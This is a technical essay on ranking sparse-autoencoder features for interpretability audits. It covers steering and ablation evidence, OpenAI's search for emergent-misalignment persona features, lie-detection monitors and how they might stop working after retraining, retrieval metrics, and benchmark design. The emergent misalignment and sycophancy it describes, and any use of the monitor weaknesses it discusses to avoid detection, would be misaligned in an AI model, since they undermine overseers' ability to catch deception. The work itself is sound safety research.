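One of their examples shows how this affects a ranking. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to 35.3%. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient estimates were close to both results. The team picked this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

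The next table is better evidence. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the team found the candidate with the largest response per unit of steering, then counted how often each score had ranked that candidate first.

| Ranked by | Small push | Push equal to the feature's maximum value | Push of five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
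| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random choice (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

FDFI and the probe did no better than chance at any steering strength. Attribution was perfect at low strengths but hardly better than chance at the highest. At five times the maximum, its estimates were off by more than half their own size for 65% to 74% of the FDFI candidates. Anthropic's team used about that strength on Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy feature. An auditor who plans to steer that hard should rank features by their measured effects in actual steering runs.

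Attribution also chose better groups of up to ten features to ablate together. On held-out prompts, its groups had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than those chosen by mean difference in 24. It beat FDFI in 23, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks. Adding up single-feature estimates can also get the direction of a group's effect wrong. On a prompt about Italy, the summed estimates for two groups of ten features predicted that ablation would make the right answer more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

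### Input features and output features

A causal score can also describe what a feature does in general, rather than its effect on one behaviour. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mostly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mostly influence what the model writes next. Their input and output scores both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes, which they find by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores.

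The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and push the feature up by ten times the largest feature value there. They then find the token on the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, the score is approximately:

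$$S_{out}=\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

This takes one forward pass per feature and no examples of the target behaviour. One feature in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. In general, features in early layers had high input scores, features in late layers had high output scores, and features in middle layers had low scores on both.

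Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a steering benchmark, but this compares their results with AxBench's published scores. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, the filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (a factor of 1.2). The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, which may be the easier ones. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

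More seriously for an audit, the output score can miss deception expressed in ordinary words, as can the token test in Gerlach's method. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can have a coherent causal effect without pushing the output in a fixed direction.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives some idea of how many features a token test would cover. Liu and Deng read each feature's promoted tokens from the model's weights and checked whether the tokens formed a coherent group. Averaged over layers, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models passed, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. For features that passed, the token lists did describe real effects. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating the feature that passed changed the score of its top listed token more than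 ablating a matched feature without a coherent list did.

A low output score is therefore a poor reason to drop a candidate from a search for deception, even though auditors can expect little effect from using that feature to steer towards a particular word or topic. This is particularly true at the middle layers, where most features score low.

### Predicting which features will steer well

Much of the work of steering comes from trying several strengths for each feature. *Look Before You Steer* tests whether the strength a feature needs can be predicted from the SAE's weights. For each feature, it measures the smallest strength that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts, and compares that strength with how closely the feature's direction resembles those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

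Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and the push needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared near the end of Gemma 2 2B, and in Qwen3 8B there was no relationship among the features that responded. The keyword search used to detect refusals missed 42.5% of them in a check, so the true correlations may be somewhat stronger. Even so, geometry predicted only the order of the features and almost nothing about how strong a push each one needed.

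Features in crowded regions may be easy to steer because pushing along one feature's direction also pushes along its neighbours' directions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. How easily a feature can be steered may therefore depend as much on its neighbours as on the feature itself.

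Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found a related problem in GPT-2 small, where steering crowded features disturbed more features at a later layer (a correlation of 0.47). The study covers 300 features in each of four models. Predictions that combined geometry, activation patterns and direct effects on the output had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of features disturbed, much higher than predictions from firing frequency alone. The most useful single predictor varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the output. In that model, the features that Duan's method picked as clean caused about a quarter less disturbance, relative to their effect, than those it picked as messy.

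An auditor can use these predictions to decide which steering strengths to try first, but should not use them to rank a feature higher. A feature that is easy to steer but has wide side effects is weaker evidence about what controls a behaviour than one that is hard to steer but has a specific effect.

### OpenAI's search for misaligned personas

The best-known safety result from a two-stage search concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible in GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features:

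1. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after the bad training and ranked features by how much their average activation rose.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 at a fixed strength.
3. For the features that caused the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent, and kept the best ten.

Steering with any of the ten features made the original model misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the badly trained models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) runs both tests on open models, with the same limit on incoherence.

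The team numbered the features by their first-stage rank, and the ten were 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. An auditor who read only the top 200 by activation would have seen four of them. The strongest, ranked 10th, was a "toxic persona" feature that fires on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others had labels that a search for misalignment would miss, such as "first person narrative". Nobody knows how many causal features ranked below the cutoff at 1,000.

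The first stage also kept only features whose activation had risen. OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation had fallen most. Several were related to a helpful assistant persona and were causally linked to aligned behaviour. A first stage should therefore keep features with large changes in either direction.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the activation ranking with attribution. They sampled good and bad replies to the same prompts from a single misaligned model, and ranked features by how much more they contributed to the bad replies. This removes the need for a second, well-behaved model in the first stage. They applied a mean-ablation form of the attribution formula to the projection of the model's activation onto each feature's direction, instead of to the SAE's value for that feature. A feature could therefore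 score well without firing. They recommend using replies the model wrote itself, because the aim is to find what caused the model to write them.

They tried this on 35 pairs of replies from a model trained on bad health advice and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For both models, they steered with the top 100 features from each ranking. The attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The post shows this in charts without giving counts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

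The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long-form political argument, and the replies it produces as provocative and incendiary. The graders may have been partly reacting to an extreme tone. The researchers compared their results with steering by random features, which rules out the explanation that any strong steering would have had the same effect, but doesn't rule out the influence of tone.

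These are the closest published examples to the search an auditor would run, and both were fairly easy cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, could grade it automatically, and had a copy of the model from before the training that caused it.

### Monitoring needs a different ranking

A feature with no causal effect can still be a good warning sign. For example, it may activate because the model has lied, even if it didn't help produce the lie.

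| Feature | Fires on deceptive replies | Fires on honest replies | Lying rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting an earlier statement | 70% | 1% | 40% |
| Pleasing the user | 95% | 80% | 15% |

The first feature belongs at the top of a list for monitoring and the bottom of a list for intervention. The second belongs at the bottom for monitoring, because it fires too often on honest replies to be a useful alarm, and at the top for intervention, because removing it prevents most of the lies. Averaging the two kinds of score into a single ranking might put a mediocre third feature above both.

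Published work has not yet tested whether causally weak features are useful as monitors. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their misalignment tests still scored zero. Misalignment appeared in those tests only when bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. This early warning is useful, but it came from the feature with the strongest causal effect. The argument for monitoring causally weak features rests on reasoning like the smoke-detector example, and on the fact that a monitor only has to predict.

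For monitoring, an auditor should rank features by how well they detect new kinds of deception at an acceptable rate of false alarms. For intervention, the auditor should rank them by their effect at the planned intervention strength and count side effects against them. Ablating a feature may change nothing if another feature carries the same information, so the auditor should ablate both together before concluding that neither matters.

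A monitor built on a causally weak feature needs more frequent checks. If the feature responds to a by-product of lying, such as a contradiction, further training could remove the contradictions without stopping the lies. The auditor should retest the monitor on new deceptive replies whenever the developer updates the model.

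## Measuring a ranking and deciding when to stop

An auditor may have several rankings of the same dictionary, for instance one by selection value, one by label and one by attribution. Retrieval researchers compare rankings with a few standard measures, each suited to a different decision. These measures describe only the features the auditor has judged, so deciding when to stop also requires some evidence about the unread features.

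### Four measures of one list

Suppose six features in a dictionary are relevant to an audit question. A ranking puts four of them at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the other two far down the list.

Precision at *k* (P@*k*) is the share of the first *k* features that are relevant. Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant features that appear in the first *k*. Here P@10 is 4/10 and recall at 10 is 4/6.

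Average precision takes the precision at each rank where a relevant feature appears, adds these up and divides by the total number of relevant features. The two that the search did not find count as zero:

$$AP=\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{4}{8}\right)=0.49$$

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives each relevant feature a credit that shrinks with its rank *i*, then divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking:

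$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

In the binary version, *rel* is 1 for a relevant feature and 0 for any other. The example list has a DCG of 2.25, and a list with all six relevant features at the top has a DCG of 3.30, so the example list's nDCG@10 is 2.25/3.30, or 0.68. The next table adds a second list, which has its four relevant features at ranks 7 to 10.

| Measure | Ranks 1, 3, 4, 8 | Ranks 7, 8, 9, 10 | Audit decision |
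|---|---|---|---|
| P@5 | 0.60 | 0 | Is a quick first look worthwhile? |
| P@10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Which ranking makes best use of ten inspections? |
| Recall@10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Can the audit support a claim that something is absent? |
| Average precision | 0.49 | 0.19 | Which scoring method is best if budgets will vary? |
| nDCG@10 | 0.68 | 0.37 | Which ranking is best if reading may end early? |

nDCG can also handle degrees of relevance. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives the usual formula, in which an item with grade *g* earns 2^*g* − 1. If an auditor gives grade 2 to features that change a behaviour and grade 1 to features that only accompany it, they earn 3 and 1.

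### Why k should equal the budget

An auditor who reads ten features finds the same four from either list in the table. Average precision and nDCG score the first list much higher, but the difference matters only if the auditor might stop before the tenth feature. With a fixed budget, the auditor should set *k* to the number of inspections it allows.

P@*k* can favour the wrong ranking when *k* is smaller than the number of features an auditor can inspect. Suppose one ranking has 9 relevant features in its first 10 places and 20 in its first 200, while another has 5 in its first 10 and 60 in its first 200. The first has the higher P@10, but an auditor who can inspect 200 features should use the second.

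A good ranking can have a low P@*k*. If only 20 relevant features exist, even a perfect ranking has a P@200 of 0.10. Setting *k* to the number of relevant features lets a perfect ranking score 1, and Stanford NLP calls this measure R-precision. Computing it requires knowing the number of relevant features, which retrieval researchers usually approximate from pooled judgements.

AUC, the chance that a random relevant feature outranks a random irrelevant one, is a bad way to measure a ranking of a large dictionary. If 20 relevant features all rank around 1,300 out of 131,072, the AUC is 0.99, yet an auditor who reads the top 200 features finds none of them.

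### A ranking test on a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used these measures on features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Examining each feature took about 40 requests to a language model, so they wanted to know which features it should examine first. In each request, the language model was given four stretches of protein that activated the feature and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right at least half the time, compared with one time in five for random guessing. Of 141 features, 17 passed.

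The team ranked the features by two signals that need no language model. Stability measures how closely a feature matches one in SAEs trained from different random starting points. Residue precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall on its most common amino acid.

| Ranking | Average precision | Passing features in the first 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Residue precision | 0.77 | 12 |
| Stability | 0.40 | 9 |
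| Random order (expected) | – | 2 |

The comparison is exploratory because Jedryszek and Crook thought of residue precision only after noticing, on these same features, that it was associated with the judge's accuracy. The difference in average precision is statistically significant, but the difference between 12 and 9 finds is not.

The winning signal may also have predicted the judge's tendencies better than it predicted interpretability. A rule based only on which amino acids the feature had fired on picked the odd one out slightly more often than the judge did (36% against 34%), and 16 of the 17 passing features also passed under that rule. Both the ranking and the judge therefore favoured features for a single amino acid. An auditor would create the same problem by using labels to rank features and then asking a language model to judge relevance from the same labels.

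Because the team had judged all 141 features, they could also see which passing features each signal missed. Requiring a stability of at least 0.5 kept nine of the 17, but only one of the five for functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. An auditor who reads only 100 of 131,072 features can't check for misses this way.

### What the unread features may contain

Suppose 40 of those 100 features are relevant. P@100 is then 0.40, which is excellent for such a large dictionary, but the other 130,972 features could include anywhere from zero to thousands of relevant ones.

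Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that judgements of the inspected items alone can't put a useful limit on the number of relevant items missed. For example, two dictionaries could have the same scores and the same 100 judgements, even if none of the unread features were relevant in one and all of them were in the other. The auditor would have the same evidence for both, so a valid limit would have to allow for all 130,972 unread features being relevant.

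The auditor therefore has to read some of the low-ranked features, chosen at random. If a sample of *n* contains no relevant features, the 95% upper bound on the relevant share of the unread features is:

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

At that share, a sample of *n* would have only a 5% chance of containing no relevant features. For *n* = 300, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1,300 features. Lawyers who review documents call this share *elusion*. Even with elusion below 1%, an auditor who has found 40 features and may have missed as many as 1,300 can claim a recall of only 3%.

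Increasing the sample size only slowly lowers the upper limit on how many relevant features the auditor could have missed. The next table shows how many unread features an auditor must sample, without finding any relevant ones, to rule out a given number of misses with 95% confidence.

| Misses to rule out | Features to sample | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 390 | 6.5 hours |
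| 100 or more | 3,900 | 64 hours |
| 10 or more | 34,000 | 565 hours |

A better procedure can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on how many features must be read, even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each one. Any reliable procedure that rules out ten or more misses, and succeeds 95% of the time when there are none, must read about 11,800 unread features on average.

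These bounds also assume that the reader recognises every relevant feature in the sample. If readers recognise only 80% of them, the limit of 1,300 misses rises to about 1,600. A faulty test can distort the estimate much more. When Jedryszek and Crook limited their judge to 16 tokens per answer, it scored 17% on 20 features with a known, simple pattern, which is no better than guessing. With 512 tokens it scored 97%. An auditor using the 16-token judge could have sampled thousands of features, found none that were relevant and wrongly concluded that there were none. Mixing some features of known relevance into the sample would expose the fault.

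### Sampling designs that support stronger claims

The definition of relevance can exclude most of the dictionary before sampling starts. If a feature counts as relevant only when zero-ablating it changes the deceptive replies in the contrast set, a feature that never fires on those prompts or replies can't qualify. Suppose 20,000 features fire at least once and the auditor has read 100 of them. If a sample of 300 from the remaining 19,900 again contains no relevant features, the upper bound on missed features is about 200 instead of 1,300. This bound applies only to those prompts and replies, not to features that would matter in other situations.

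Sampling mostly from the features just below the cutoff, where misses are most likely, is a good way to find more relevant features but a poor way to bound the total number of misses. Suppose the auditor takes 200 of the 300 from ranks 101 to 2,000 and 100 from everything below, and none are relevant. With 97.5% confidence in each part, there are at most about 35 misses in ranks 101 to 2,000, but there could be up to 4,700 below them.

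Sometimes the list of candidates is itself too long to judge in full, as when an auditor passes 2,000 features to a later stage. The auditor can then sample both sides of the cutoff. If *L* is a lower bound on the number of relevant features inside the list and *U* is an upper bound on the number outside it, then:

$$\text{recall}\ge\frac{L}{L+U}$$

If 40 of 200 sampled candidates are relevant and none of 300 sampled from the rest are, *L* is about 290 and *U* about 1,580, so recall is at least 16%.

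The auditor must set the ranking and cutoff before looking at the sample. If the sample reveals a missed feature and the auditor changes the score to catch others like it, the auditor can't use the same sample to certify the new ranking. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend using the sample already examined for design and drawing a new one for the next check.

Random reading also takes time that the auditor could have spent further down the ranked list. In OpenAI's search for persona features, four of the ten strongest ranked between 101 and 400. An auditor who had time to inspect 400 features, and read the top 100 in order and 300 others at random, would probably have missed all four.

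### How legal reviewers decide to stop

In a large lawsuit, lawyers may have to find most of the relevant documents in a collection too big to read. They often use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents, lawyers judge a batch, and the software learns from their judgements and ranks the rest again. An auditor who recalculates scores after each batch of features does much the same thing.

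Many reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, typically 50 or 200. According to *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), this rule often gives low recall or saves little work. OpenAI's ten persona features show both problems, if we count only those ten as relevant. The fourth ranked 89th, the fifth 249th and the last 573rd. A reviewer who stopped after 50 irrelevant features in a row would have reached rank 139 and found only four of the ten. With a limit of 200, the reviewer would have found all ten but continued to rank 773.

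Other reviewers check a random sample after each batch and stop the first time it looks good enough. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this is biased, because every extra check is another chance to get a lucky sample. Suppose 1% of the unread features are relevant. A single sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no relevant features, but over ten checks the chance that at least one sample contains none is about 40%. An auditor who plans ten checks can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, but each check then needs a fresh sample of 528 features rather than 299.

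The mistake can have legal consequences. Lewis and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned parties for missing recall targets they had promised to meet.

Under the team's own rule, people outside the main review first judge a random sample of documents for relevance. The main reviewers stop once they have found enough of the relevant documents in that sample. The table shows how many they must find for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

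| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |

The first row is easy to check. If the review has found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it has found all 14 is below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. This rule avoids the bias because it fixes the required number in advance. A small sample takes less work to collect but often adds more work later, because the review must continue until it finds the hardest of the 14. For one category of news stories, the largest review effort in 100 trials was 14 times as large with 14 relevant documents as with 30.

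For features, collecting the sample is the main obstacle. If 20 features out of 131,072 are relevant, an auditor must judge about 6,500 random features to find each relevant one. The rule is practical only for broad criteria. If 1% of the dictionary is relevant, finding 14 relevant features takes about 1,400 judgements.

Reviewers can stop sooner if they assume that relevant documents become rarer down the ranking in a regular pattern. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) fits a curve to this decline. In one set of medical literature reviews with a recall target of 90%, its best-known variant, a Poisson process with a hyperbolic curve, required reading 15% of the documents and met the target in 90% of the reviews.

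The rule from Lewis and colleagues met the recall target in 93% of cases but required reading 64% of the documents. The curve is useful only if relevant items thin out in a regular way down the ranking, and the persona features did not. None ranked between 90 and 248, and then three appeared within 26 places.

A recall target may also be the wrong goal. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes stopping based on the value of further reading for the decision at hand. If one confirmed feature is enough to delay a model's release, the auditor can stop once they find it. If the auditor considers a feature worth inspecting only when it has at least a 1% chance of being relevant, finding no relevant features in a sample of 300 unread ones suggests that the average unread feature falls below that threshold. Stopping may then be sensible even though the auditor still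 can't rule out having missed 1,300 relevant features.

### Near-duplicate features

All the measures so far count each relevant feature as a separate success. Like the probability ranking principle, they assume that a feature's usefulness doesn't depend on what else the auditor has read. Feature splitting breaks this assumption. If the eleven "San Francisco" features in Anthropic's largest SAE filled the first eleven places, P@11 would be 1.0 for a question about San Francisco, but the later features might add little to the first.

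Text collections have the same problem. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) cites a collection of government web pages in which more than 17% of the documents were essentially duplicates. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture slides *Novelty & Diversity* (2014) report that average precision on that collection fell by 20.2% when researchers counted near-duplicates as irrelevant.

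Clarke and colleagues' solution, α-nDCG, divides a question into aspects and gives less credit each time an aspect recurs. The credit for the feature at rank *k* is:

$$G(k)=\sum_{i}J(k,i)\,(1-\alpha)^{r_i}$$

*J*(*k*, *i*) is 1 if the feature at rank *k* covers aspect *i* and 0 otherwise, and *r_i* is the number of higher-ranked features that cover the same aspect. With α = 0.5, the first feature to cover an aspect scores 1 for it, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The rest of the calculation is the same as for nDCG.

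For a deception audit, the aspects could be omitting facts, inventing facts and giving false reassurance. Suppose a dictionary has three features for omitting facts and one for each of the other two aspects.

| First four features | nDCG@4 | α-nDCG@4 | Aspects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, omission, omission, invention | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 |
| Omission, invention, reassurance, omission | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

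In the original derivation, α is the chance that a positive judgement is correct. A second omission feature still receives some credit because the judge may have been wrong about the first. More reliable judgements therefore justify a higher α.

The last column is subtopic recall, which is easier to explain in an audit report. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (2018) notes that it counts only the first relevant item for each aspect and treats all aspects as equally important. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) uses a weighted version, so an auditor could make omission count twice as much as false reassurance. Either version would have exposed the weakness of the protein study's stability cutoff, which kept about half of the passing features but lost nearly all of those for functional sites.

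The choice of measure can change which search method looks better. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, which assumes that the top results are relevant and searches for more like them. It improved ordinary nDCG, but the improvement disappeared under α-nDCG with α = 0.5. An auditor who expands a list by looking for features similar to those already found will probably see the same effect.

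After the reading stage, the auditor may need to ablate near-duplicates together, so moving them down the reading order and noting which feature they resemble is better than deleting them.

### Concepts spread over several features

Two features with almost the same label are not always duplicates. One may fire on hidden bank accounts and the other on hidden emails, so the auditor needs both to cover concealment. SAE training encourages such divisions through feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described.

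Firing patterns can distinguish the two cases. Suppose an auditor has ten deceptive replies and three features that never fire on honest replies. The table scores the features by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*.

| Feature | Deceptive replies it fires on | F1 on all ten | F1 on the replies G misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 to 6 | 0.75 | – |
| H | 1 to 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
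| J | 7 to 10 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The two best individual features are G and H, but together they cover only six replies. G and J cover all ten. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, build groups this way with a method called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the examples of a concept, according to human annotations.
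2. Remove the examples on which it fires.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the examples that remain, and repeat.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the F1 of the whole group, which counts as firing when any member does.

They tested it on SAEs for two image models, using photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as a bird's belly pattern. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the annotations better than single features. The method usually worked best when it chose features by a score that favours precision over recall, since other features in the group can cover what one misses. When they allowed up to 20 features per group in one SAE, half of the 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer.

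Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a feature that matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE with random weights. Their largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, and the correction would matter even more in a typical language-model audit, where dictionaries are larger. As a second check, an auditor can shuffle the "deceptive" and "honest" labels and run the same search again.

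A good match also doesn't prove that the group responds to the concept itself. The team used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching group switched on or off. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, the groups' matching scores barely correlated with their response to edits.

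An auditor can adapt this test by rewriting deceptive replies as honest ones, changing as little else as possible. A group that represents the deception should activate on the original but not on the rewrite. If it activates on both, it probably represents the topic or style they share.

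## Building a benchmark for feature retrieval

Precision at *k* and similar measures can compare two ranking methods only if both search the same feature dictionary for the same thing and someone has judged the results. Retrieval researchers use shared test collections for this. The closest equivalent for model features is SAEScientist-Bench, but none of its concepts concern deception, bias or harm. A safety benchmark could borrow much of its design from text search. Relevance judging would be the hardest part to borrow, because a judge can assess a document by reading it but usually has to run experiments to assess a feature.

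### Cranfield tests and pooled judgements

The original Cranfield collection had 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Because the documents, requests and judgements stayed the same, any difference in scores had to come from the search method. Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, argues that this control makes experiments more powerful and cheaper than studies of people using search systems. But the design also reduces relevance to similarity of topic, as Voorhees notes in the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. For features, that is only the topical grade of relevance, so a safety benchmark has to define its judgements more strictly.

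TREC's collections were too large for judges to read in full, so its organisers used pooling:

1. Each research group submits a ranked list for every query.
2. The organisers take the top documents from each list, for example the first 100, and merge them into a pool.
3. They reorder the pool so that judges can't see which system found a document or where it ranked.
4. Judges read everything in the pool.
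5. When scoring the lists, the organisers count every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

The last step can be unfair to a method that did not contribute to the pool. Suppose a dictionary has 20 relevant features and the pool contains 12 of them. An old method finds eight, all in the pool, while a new method finds ten, of which only four are in the pool.

| Method | Recall according to the pool | True recall |
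|---|---|---|
| Old | 8/12 = 67% | 8/20 = 40% |
| New | 4/12 = 33% | 10/20 = 50% |

The new method is better but gets half the score. Organisers can check for this problem by removing the relevant items that only one method contributed to the pool, then scoring that method again. A large drop suggests that a new method would also score unfairly low.

Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that a pool of constant size covers a smaller share of the documents as the collection grows, until it is no longer safe to assume that the judges have seen nearly all the relevant ones. Search systems also tend to favour documents that contain the query's own words, and a very large collection has enough of these to fill the pool. A large feature dictionary could have the same problem if label search supplies most of the pool. Features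 with "deception" in their labels would crowd out a feature that is active during lies but has an unrelated label.

Adding a random sample is a partial remedy. TREC's 2006 track for very large collections judged a shallow pool, then used the results to draw a random sample of further documents (Soboroff, 2007). The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool. For features, a sample would also show roughly how many relevant ones the pool had missed, although a precise estimate takes a lot of reading.

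### From documents to features

| Part of the design | Text search | Feature search |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A fixed set of documents | One SAE's dictionary, for a fixed model and layer |
| Query | A written information need | An audit question that states the grade of relevance it requires |
| Submission | A ranked list of documents | A ranked list of features |
| Pool | Top documents from many systems | Top features from label search, activation scores, attribution and AI agents |
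| Judgement | Someone reads the document | Someone reads activating texts and tests the feature on new prompts |

Pooling, like merging ranked lists, needs methods that make different mistakes, so several scores based on the same firing counts would add little.

The judges also need prompts that the ranking methods have not used, so that an accidental pattern in the contrast set can't mislead both.

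### SAEScientist-Bench

In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues gave AI agents 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, because three concepts appear at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts include six languages, cats, gardening advice, tax filing, job postings and weather forecasts. For each task, an agent searches 131,072 features and submits one.

The team scores the feature on texts that the agent has not seen. Eight contain the concept, eight are hard negatives and four are unrelated. For Portuguese, the hard negatives include an English sentence about Portuguese grammar and a sentence in Spanish. Agents also wrote their own hard negatives. Claude Opus 5 tested one candidate for "cat" with a value of 32.9 on a sentence about a pet cat, 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". It correctly rejected the feature because it detected the letters "cat".

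Each submission gets three scores, and the overall score is their average. For each task, the team compares agents with a reference feature, which it calls the expert baseline.

| Score | What it measures | Reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | How high the feature's activation ranks in the dictionary, relative to the reference feature | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | AUC for separating the concept from the other texts, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
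| Steering | How much steering adds the concept to replies, beyond the unsteered model or a random direction | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | Average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The ten agents' overall scores ranged from 50.27 to 65.82. The top three can't be reliably ranked because they were within one point of each other, and scores typically varied by a point or more between repeated runs. The clearest result is that agents came close to the reference on detecting a concept but reached only about half its steering score. This fits the earlier evidence that a feature can respond reliably to a concept without affecting the output much.

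Finding the reference feature was often easier than choosing it. In 60 investigations, Claude Opus 5 included it among its candidates 57 times but submitted it only 25 times. In 27 cases, it tested the reference feature directly and then chose another. The candidate lists could be long, so the feature did not necessarily rank high. But an auditor can read more than one feature, and a benchmark that accepts only one can't measure how useful an agent's whole list would be.

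### The cost of having one right answer

The reference feature is not always the best. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature that steered slightly better and separated the texts equally well.

| | Reference feature | GPT-5.6 Sol's feature |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steering score | 85.00 | 88.75 |
| Average activation rank in the dictionary | 13 | 643 |
| Rank score | 100 | 3.97 |
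| Overall score | 95.0 | 64.2 |

The rank score accounts for the whole gap. If the average ranks of the submitted and reference features are *r* and *r*_ref, the formula is:

$$\text{Rank}=100\times\frac{2\,r_{\text{ref}}}{r+r_{\text{ref}}}$$

This favors features that activate strongly, even though a weaker feature can be more selective. On one of Sol's own probes, an English passage about the Portuguese language, the reference feature had a value of 33.67 and Sol's had a value of zero, so Sol's feature could be more useful for an audit.

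The steering score ignores damage to the replies. On the real estate task, two features that agents submitted scored 90.0 and 94.4, compared with 39.4 for the reference. But the judge, GPT-4o, marked 32.5% and 52.5% of their outputs as broken or unusable. A benchmark should report such damage beside the steering score or limit it in advance.

Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts to check candidate reference features, then scored the chosen features on the same texts. The reference's activation score of 98.92 is therefore probably higher than it would be on new texts.

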